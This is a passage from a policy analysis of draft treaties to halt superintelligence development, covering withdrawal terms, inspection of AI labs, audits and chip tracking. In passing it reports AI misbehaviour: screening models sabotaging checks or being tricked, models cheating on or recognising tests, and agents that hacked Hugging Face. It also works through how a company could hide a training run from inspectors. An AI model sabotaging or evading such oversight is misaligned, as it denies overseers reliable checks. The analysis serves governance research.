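The United States and China could amend any article by agreeing between themselves. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council adopted it. A country that joined to stop large training runs could therefore be required a year later to switch off models that its hospitals use every day.

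A member could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give twelve months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it.

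Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than those they readily found in earlier treaties. They admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, since North Korea left the NPT and accepted sanctions in order to build nuclear weapons. If the United States decided to leave, it would be unlikely to spend its last year as a member dismantling its own data centres. They mention a stronger option, in which each country installs a switch in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. That would make leaving much harder, but it would also give each government a way to damage the other's economy.

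### When the ban would end

The draft has no expiry date, and none of its articles sets conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the discussion around the text, Scher and colleagues suggest some:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals that people intend
- experts agree that the methods would also work on superintelligence
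- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to continue development.

Governments could add other conditions, for instance about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because none of this is in the articles, the United States and China could end the ban whenever both wanted to, either by amendment or by accepting much higher thresholds. Either of them could also keep it in place for ever. But a deadlock would weaken the ban if better training methods appeared despite the research rules and the two governments couldn't agree to lower the thresholds.

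Critics of long pauses argue that a pause without an exit plan will eventually collapse, and that the race will then restart at great speed, possibly with more chips than before. But nobody can write good safety conditions for a science that barely exists, and the Council could judge the evidence once researchers have some. A treaty could also set a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to write the conditions. This seems better than leaving them out, because otherwise whichever two leaders are in office could settle the matter in private.

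Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would prepare for a halt lasting decades, since governments could always end it early.

### The costs that Scher and colleagues concede

The most obvious drawback of a ban is losing the benefits of the AI it would prevent. The exemptions would preserve some of those benefits, particularly in medicine, but not the gains from more capable general models. Companies and investors would also lose money.

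The paper says the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which may overstate the loss. American companies could keep running their best existing models, and no Chinese company could legally train a new one on the same scale. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and would no longer benefit from having more chips for training.

Inspection could also leak secrets. Foreign officials would see the code for medium-sized training runs, and the technical body would pass what it learned to both governments. Rules against taking storage devices off site wouldn't stop an inspector from remembering a clever method.

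Scher and colleagues would keep officials' new powers over researchers and computing narrow, make their use transparent and place them under several countries' control, to limit the risk of abuse. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. Those precedents show that such powers are possible, but they are less reassuring for researchers in countries without independent courts.

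### Two countries first, or everyone from the start?

*Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other nations would join later. The Council might never have any other members.

The alternative is a treaty open to every country from the start. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this approach. It sets the same training limits but puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge, with quite different rules:

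- Every member has one vote in an annual conference that decides policy and the budget.
- The Executive Council has 15 members. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain have permanent seats, and the conference elects the other ten to represent different regions.
- Most Council decisions, including challenge inspections, need only a majority, so the other members could send inspectors into the United States or China over their objections.
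- A developer must report a medium-sized training run in advance, but 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval.
- The agency keeps information about lawful training runs to itself.
- All members pay for the agency, whereas in the paper only Council members pay.
- Any member can block an amendment by rejecting it.

The research rules also differ, and the paper's would leave more room for research into AI that replaces workers. The paper restricts new training methods only if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute needed to reach it, while the website's text covers improvements in capability and efficiency more generally.

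History gives only mixed support to the usual argument for starting with two countries, which is speed. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of on-and-off talks to agree on START, a treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals, while a committee of eighteen nations produced the NPT in roughly three. Day-to-day decisions might also be faster in the larger body. If its Council can't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those present decides. Ten members are enough for a quorum, so six votes could change the training limit for the whole world. Neither superpower is likely to accept that, which is probably a better argument than speed for the two-country design.

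*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the same trade-off. A centralised agency needs more trust between its members, and governments may doubt that it would be independent of the most powerful among them. A deal between two countries would let each satisfy itself that the other was complying, while giving up as little autonomy as possible.

The two-country design has less legitimacy. Nearly 200 governments would be subject to rules that two governments write and can change at will. Even those that stayed outside would face restrictions on chips, and possibly force if they tried to build superintelligence. Many of them accept the NPT's unequal terms, but they at least take part in its review conferences and have a say in the inspecting agency.

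Countries that make chips and chip-making machines have more power to object. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese consent for every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even between members. The Netherlands would be giving Beijing a veto over sales by its most important exporter without getting a vote itself. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips. Scher and colleagues allow for extra Council seats for states with "specific leverage over AI development", and the Netherlands and South Korea, a major producer of memory for AI chips, would be obvious candidates. The website's version doesn't guarantee either of them a seat, although it gives permanent seats to France and Russia.

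Taiwan is harder to include, because China regards it as part of its own territory. Both versions suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it says that it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. This would work better with the website's agency than with the paper's technical body, because China would have a veto over the technical body. Taiwan might reasonably fear that inspections of its chip factories would serve Beijing's other interests.

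Countries without advanced AI would also want something in return. Under the NPT, countries that renounced nuclear weapons could expect access to peaceful nuclear technology. The AI drafts are fairer in one way, because they limit new training equally in every country, including the United States and China. But companies that already have powerful models could keep them, and nobody else could legally train models as powerful.

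In exchange, members could own large chip clusters, and their requests to buy more chips would be approved by default. Outsiders' requests would be denied by default. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and the website's version adds voluntary funding to help them use safe AI. Unless members tightened the rules, outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet. A country that doesn't want to own a data centre would therefore lose little by staying out, though it would also pose little danger.

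Starting with the United States and China looks more achievable, provided that the chip-producing states join the talks early. The two countries can agree on limits by themselves, but they can't control the chip supply without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

### A route in six stages

Appendix C of the paper describes how the two countries might get there. Scher and colleagues present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation:

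1. The leaders of both countries promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They begin tracking chips and studying ways to verify an agreement.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before very large training runs. Every year they exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems, with the purpose, hardware and data centres of each, but not the weights or algorithms.
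3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how each other's chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, economic disruption, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Confidence-building of this kind has often preceded arms control, and the early stages require little of either side. But limits on training start only at the fourth stage, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that delay lets chips spread and models become more dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against taking smaller steps first, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could suddenly make faster action possible. If that happens, the early stages would still be useful, because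 governments would already have worked out how to inspect each other.

The last stage also shows that the draft is a postponement. People who want a permanent ban on replacing human workers would need a different treaty, or at least much stricter conditions for lifting this ban.

### Other plans

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier text that Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI helped to write, is much simpler. It would mainly ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute. Whether that stopped AGI would depend on the size of the cap and how quickly training methods improved.

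ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop the development of AI that people can't control. They would then set up international institutions to keep rogue developers or rivalry between states from undermining those measures. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling at its historical rate of threefold a year, it would fall about 3.5 billion-fold (3^20) over the 20 years. The trend surely wouldn't continue for that long, but even a small part of that fall would require repeated cuts to any compute limit or strict controls on research.

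The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, prefers a treaty that pauses AI only when the danger becomes too great. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended this design. Government AI safety institutes would decide when the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. The Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* says at least the United States and China should sign.

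Existing models and narrow AI would be unaffected. Another posting of the proposal would also let developers build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it says people accept for nuclear reactors. Experience alone couldn't show this, because a regulator would need about 150,000 years (3 ÷ 0.002%) of combined operation without a loss of control to be 95% confident. Nuclear engineers can calculate such small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

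A conditional treaty would probably be easier to sign, because countries give up little until the institutes call for a pause. Its success depends on whether the institutes can recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues think they can't, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. The institutes are also part of the governments whose companies they would have to stop.

The best-known plan of 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would allow AGI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it in July as a scenario. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the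 plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

Even this slowdown would transform the economy. GDP might double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the page for a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. A forum post with the same title says the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly creates better AI, but that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A would therefore cause the mass replacement of labour that a ban on AGI is supposed to prevent, though more gradually and with more time to share the proceeds.

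Some prominent calls for a ban come without a treaty text. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree that it is safe or whether the public wants it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no step for asking the public. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a separate call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants national leaders to agree on a global pause at a summit, and cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause.

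The more detailed plans compare as follows:

| Plan | What it forbids | Who takes part | How long it lasts | Would it stop AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | United States and China, then others | Until both governments agree to end it | Mostly, through the training and research limits |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Much the same | All countries from the start | No end date, but a Council majority can change the limits | Mostly, for the same reason |
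| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | Individual countries, then international institutions | 20 years | Only if people couldn't control it |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development that safety institutes judge too risky | At least the United States and China | Until the risk is acceptable | Only if the risk of losing control was too high |
| AI Futures Project | Runaway intelligence explosions | United States, China and other major powers | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | No |

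A government worried mainly about jobs would get little from the conditional treaty or Plan A. The draft by Scher and colleagues would suit it better, but the government should probably ask for some changes. Article I could name AGI as well as superintelligence, and the exemptions could exclude systems meant to replace large numbers of workers. The treaty could also require a plan for unemployment before the ban could be lifted, so that solving alignment would not be enough.

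## What could auditors and inspectors learn inside the companies?

Most of the evidence on whether a country is keeping a ban would be inside a handful of companies, so nearly every detailed plan would send in inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven of them. Six would also allow challenge inspections at short notice. These inspections work best at sites that a state has declared to the inspectors. Finding undeclared sites takes different methods.

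### Whole-lab inspection

The most intrusive version is also the simplest to describe. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary from August, calls it whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' frontier companies, the ones that develop the most capable models. They would sit alongside employees in the offices and data centres, question them and examine the equipment. They could also read:

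- messages between employees
- work logs
- code repositories
- records of what the company's chips are doing.

Inspectors would have read-only access, so they could see a training run in the records but not start, alter or stop one. The commentary compares what they could see to what a company's head of information security can see. It argues that this access would be easy to arrange, because most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes.

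Nobody could read all this material, so AI would do most of the reading and pass suspicious items to a person. The commentary suggests using either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. Outside agents seem much better, since a cheating company could train its own to overlook the evidence.

This access would be meant partly to stop AI from designing its own successors with little human involvement. Inspectors would check whether the largest computing jobs were for research into new capabilities. They would also look at how long agents worked without supervision, how much computing power the company used to run models internally, and whether an AI had started a training run or approved a release. According to the commentary, inspectors would prevent such activity, but with read-only access they could only report it, and a government or the company would have to step in.

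Inspectors who start with the largest computing jobs would miss a lot of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. At a company with 100,000 chips, an inspector working down from the largest job would probably never reach one that small. Inspectors would be more likely to find such work by looking at code and messages.

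Inspectors with full access may still not know how to interpret what they see. The evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If experts on good terms can disagree about this, American and Chinese inspectors surely would. A treaty would do better to use rules that inspectors can check against a log, such as a rule that only a person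 may start a training run.

To enforce limits on post-training, inspectors would test a model before and after the training, and governments could block its release if it had improved too much. Inspectors could also see which skills the training data was meant to teach, such as coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and check them against a list of approved subjects, which could include safety training and narrow scientific work. This part of the proposal matters most for jobs, because a company that wants to replace accountants will probably collect many examples of accountancy work. But training on mathematics or code can also make a model better at other kinds of reasoning, so the test after training would have to cover far more than the subject taught.

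### Checks on a declared company

Governments could also adopt parts of whole-lab inspection separately. Scher lists 28 ways to support a ban on AI research, 12 of them for organisations that declare themselves and accept monitoring. The first of those 12 is AI-assisted code review, in which an AI model would screen all of a company's code, and perhaps its documents and experiment logs, for banned research. Inspectors might learn that a file contained a new training algorithm without seeing the algorithm.

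An AI model that screened a company's code could catch a prohibited method buried in a million ordinary lines. But the model can screen only what it receives, so inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted everything. Employees might also trick the model into passing forbidden code, or the model might sabotage the check or lack the skill to do it well. It would probably have the most trouble recognising a really new idea.

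Resident auditors would notice things that never appear in code, such as a team that has stopped coming to meetings or a room that staff refuse to open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done something similar since 1978, keeping full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant to observe daily operations. Occasional visits would need fewer people, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but a company could do a lot of banned work between visits.

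Resident inspectors can still miss things. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had them in 2002, when workers discovered a football-sized cavity that leaking acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel over years. A reactor is also easier to inspect than an AI laboratory, because it should do much the same thing every day, while a laboratory is always trying something new. Nuclear inspectors also work for the government that licenses the plant. A Chinese inspector in San Francisco would get less cooperation and probably couldn't order a shutdown.

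Monitoring software on work computers could reveal a researcher copying code to a memory stick or running experiments on a rented cloud account. Many employers already use such software, but without outside inspectors overseeing it. Researchers can avoid it by using a personal phone. Scher proposes that high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without their own devices, as people with classified jobs do, and that inspectors also check the door records. That would be hard on the researchers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

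The cheapest check would be to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement, at regular intervals, that the company is doing no restricted research and plans none. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires American chief executives to certify their company's accounts under threat of criminal penalties. If five signatories knew of a breach, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of refusing to sign, the chance that at least one would refuse is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). A company set on cheating would choose people who knew nothing or wouldn't refuse, so the inspectors should pick the signatories.

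Record-keeping would require more of the company, which would have to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over whatever the inspectors requested. Inspectors could compare these records with the company's products and might find a model that the recorded training couldn't have produced. Companies would probably accept this more readily than auditors in the building, but the evidence is weaker because the company writes the records. A digitally signed ledger would make it hard to alter an entry later without leaving a trace, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a false entry.

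Researchers might also have to register their plans before starting. Registration would mostly catch honest mistakes, such as a project to make chatbots cheaper to run that would also make them cheaper to train. It would also remove an excuse, since failing to register would itself be a breach. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, and a dishonest team could register a harmless plan.

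Finally, inspectors could test the models. If limits on chips and research are working, models should more or less stop improving, so a sudden gain suggests that someone has found extra computing power or a new method. Scher thinks these tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little else. But inspectors can't test a model that the company keeps hidden. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, it is also hard to tell when a gain is unexplained. Better prompting could raise a score without any breach, so a surprising score would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a violation. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or recognise them, as a former METR researcher said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

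### Training a successor on chips meant for customers

Suppose that an American company has 20,000 H100 chips and a licence to run existing models for customers, and that it secretly uses 2,000 of the chips to train a successor. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The 2,000 chips would therefore provide

2,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second

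If the company continued training a model it already had, it would pass the 10^23 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues after about 35 hours. If it trained a new model from scratch, it would reach the 10^24 limit in about two weeks. In sixty days it could use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used for R1.

Different inspectors would see different traces:

| Trace | Who would see it | What would look odd | What the company might say |
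|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Inspector reading the computing records | 2,000 chips on one job for weeks | Nothing, if it had relabelled the run as many small customer jobs |
| Electricity | Inspector in the data centre | Power use that stays level overnight | Customers get a discount for overnight work |
| Purchases | Financial auditor | Extra storage, fast network equipment and training data | The orders are for a permitted project |
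| Staffing | Resident auditor in the offices | Training specialists on call at night | They maintain the customer service |
| Finance | Financial auditor | Chips that earn nothing | They are spare capacity |

The job log is the best evidence. Serving customers usually takes many small groups of chips that work separately, while a training run links all 2,000 of its chips together. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing power is finite, so the more of it a company accounts for, the less it can hide. If the company disguised the run as customer work, an inspector could compare the log with customers' bills. The log would show 20,000 chips serving customers, but the bills would account for only 18,000.

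Companies keep spare chips for busy periods, so a 10% gap might be innocent. To find out, inspectors could rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on chips they trust and check whether the results match, a test that invented jobs would probably fail.

The electricity bill would hardly change if the chips would otherwise have been serving customers. The timing of power use would change, because customers' demand usually falls at night while a training run continues at a fairly steady rate. At about one kilowatt per chip, the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the run would draw 2 of the site's 20 megawatts. An inspector would need meters on individual racks to be sure of detecting the run.

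Auditors would learn the least from the accounts. If the company could have rented out each of the 2,000 chips for $2 an hour, it would forgo about $5.8 million in rent over the sixty days (2,000 × 24 × 60 × $2), which is too little to notice at a company with billions in revenue.

A company acting alone would probably get caught hiding an unapproved run, because it would have to falsify its job logs, bills and power readings consistently and keep its staff quiet. AI Frontiers compares this to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for a run on 2,000 chips at a declared site, but not for an experiment on eight chips.

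The odds are worse if the American government is helping. American inspectors might ignore violations, leaving only the Chinese inspectors to catch them. Harack and colleagues warn that a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors, or give secret work only to people it trusts. Where doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and continuing to check that they stay off. That would work, but the company's customers would lose their service because of a suspicion.

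### Would the inspectors steal the technology?

The main objection to whole-lab inspection is that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets, and perhaps the models themselves. Similar worries have blocked inspections before. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have to learn so much about civilian biotechnology.

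AI Frontiers replies that states can steal AI companies' secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Even if the companies stopped this, a foreign government could bribe or threaten insiders, hack the network or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods.

The premise that AI companies' secrets can be stolen is mostly sound. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have taken research from at least two frontier companies, and think there are probably many cases that the public doesn't know about. Scher also doubts that corporate security could keep out a well-resourced state. But a state that can steal some secrets may not have all of them. Harack and colleagues accept that inspection would give away nothing new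 if spies had already learned everything it could reveal, but they don't expect spying to be that reliable, or to work equally well for both sides.

Anthropic seems to still have secrets worth protecting. It made METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. This isn't decisive, since the redactions also guard against competitors that have no spy agency to steal the secrets for them. But the redactions do show that one frontier company highly values the information inspectors would see.

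The harm from a leak also depends on whether the agreement lasts. While it is in force, a stolen training method has limited use, because nobody may legally try it in a large run. If the agreement collapses, the race restarts with each side knowing the other's best ideas, and the side that was ahead loses more. The reply from AI Frontiers should therefore persuade a government that fears the race more than it values its lead, but not one that still expects to win.

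Model weights are easier to protect than ideas, because nobody can memorise them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. Inspectors should never need a copy of the weights, because they could do most of their work with messages, logs, code and computing records, and run any tests of the model on the company's own machines.

Thieves would also target inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information. An inspectorate that held notes on every frontier company would be a much more attractive target.

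Governments might accept inspection more easily if it revealed less. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart without looking inside, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Other nuclear inspectors have weighed or measured objects that stayed covered.

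Researchers have proposed several equivalents for AI:

- Brundage and colleagues would show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI summarise it for them.
- Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both governments have checked. Programs there could analyse secret code or data and release only the answer to an agreed question.
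- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to let the owner of a computing cluster prove that it ran no undeclared work. The method wouldn't show whether the declared work was legal.

These designs aren't ready for use against a determined state. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers argues that they could start now. The two disagree mainly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement must protect even military and intelligence uses of AI, while leaks are an accepted consequence of whole-lab inspection.

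They are closer to agreement on physical inspection. Harack and colleagues think that a person who walks through a data centre would learn little beyond the layout, the equipment and how it is connected. Two governments that couldn't agree on access to code could therefore still start with physical inspections. Inspecting millions of chips in detail, however, would take an enormous staff.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

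Some companies already let outsiders in, on terms that the companies largely set. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for judging how much such audits can prove:

1. Auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, with some internal documents. Companies had already piloted this.
2. Auditors spend months at the company, interview staff and see how it allocates its chips. This looked feasible by the middle of 2026.
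3. Auditors stay for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything. This might be possible in early 2027.
4. Several independent teams assume that the company may be lying. They make unannounced visits and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. This might be possible in late 2027.

The two later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Audits at the lower two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate fraud. A ban between rivals would therefore need something like the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade".

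Axios reported in July that outside testers often share one connection to a model, with usage limits so tight that they can't finish thorough tests before its release.

METR has had much better access. Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review in 2025. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI removed little that mattered to their conclusions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its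 equipment.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to inspecting a whole lab, and METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. But Anthropic invited METR in and can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic required them and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That tells readers how much they can't check, but a foreign government would want to see the material itself.

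Government institutes are more like treaty inspectors in that they answer to a state, but this also exposes them to politics. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, and reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Washington's hesitation to let a close ally test unreleased models suggests it is far from ready to let Chinese officials read the developers' messages.

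The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. It is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Other countries can't rely on these tests without seeing the rules and results.

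OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will also choose their own auditors, so Beijing would not accept the audits as proof that American training had stopped.

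## Can forbidden training be detected from the chips it needs?

A government that doesn't trust another country's auditors can still count that country's chips. People can copy an algorithm or a data set onto a memory stick, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each in 2025, and enough electricity and cooling to keep them running for weeks.

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the manufacturing process that most of the chips depend on. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there as well as in Taiwan and South Korea.

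Inspectors could track either AI chips or the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips. It draws on earlier research and expert consultations about how the United States and China might check each other's AI development, and assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Only a small share of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so inspectors who looked only for huge buildings could miss a training run spread over many small ones.

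### Finding chips and keeping track of them

Inspectors would have to start with the millions of chips that already exist. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who owned a cluster above a size limit would have to report it. Officials would compare these reports with the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a sale had no matching report, inspectors would visit the buyer. Officials could also interview data-centre technicians, pose as black-market dealers, and buy up broken chips before anyone repaired them.

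Under an appendix to the draft, officials would start with the largest clusters, monitoring all those of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. A few enormous sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so officials would be monitoring the majority within ten days. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, but Article V gives each country only 120 days to find them all and move them into declared sites. Two years looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. With only 120 days, an honest government could easily break the treaty in its first few months.

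Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory. Inspectors would follow the memory and processors through packaging, testing and assembly to their installation at a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Phone chips could leave freely, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying big tables of numbers.

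The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. For thirteen years it let inspectors wait at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. But a van can carry hundreds of AI chips, so inspectors would also have to work inside the factory.

Each country would also keep a register of its clusters and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had supervised its destruction.

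Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers rather than every one. Suppose a site has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips picked at random from the register, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded exits so that nobody could borrow chips between visits. Neither method would find chips that were never on the register.

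### Testing the limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a building, are linked by a fast connection, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect some universities and small companies but very few hobbyists. Anyone with more chips than that might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet.

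An H100 spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Sixteen chips would therefore take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a developer must report a training run. They would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which new training is illegal. A thousand chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

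Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast, and that they reach 50% of the chip's top speed. In each range below, the shorter time uses their assumptions and the longer time uses the slower speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 to 18 days | 10 to 26 weeks | 2 to 5 years |
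| 100 | 1 to 3 days | 12 to 29 days | 4 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 3 to 7 hours | 1 to 3 days | 12 to 29 days |
| 10,000 | 17 to 42 minutes | 3 to 7 hours | 1 to 3 days |

Faster chips wouldn't get around the limit, because a chip with four times the power of an H100 counts as four H100s, but less precise arithmetic could. The draft's unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a cluster that handles 4-bit numbers at four times its 16-bit speed still counts as 16 H100-equivalents. At half its top speed, such a cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about a year. Its owner would still have to train a good model with very crude arithmetic.

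The limit works fairly well against new models, since few people would wait two to five years for a model that was already behind when they started. It works less well against further training of existing models, which the draft bans above 10^23 FLOP, because 16 unmonitored chips could pass that threshold in ten weeks to six months. Scher and colleagues test their 16-chip limit against the thresholds for new models but not against this one.

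Limited memory would make this kind of cheating harder. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s are enough for about 80 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. But lighter methods, which adjust only a small part of a model, need much less memory. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. That would double all the times in the first row, but officials would have to find even smaller clusters.

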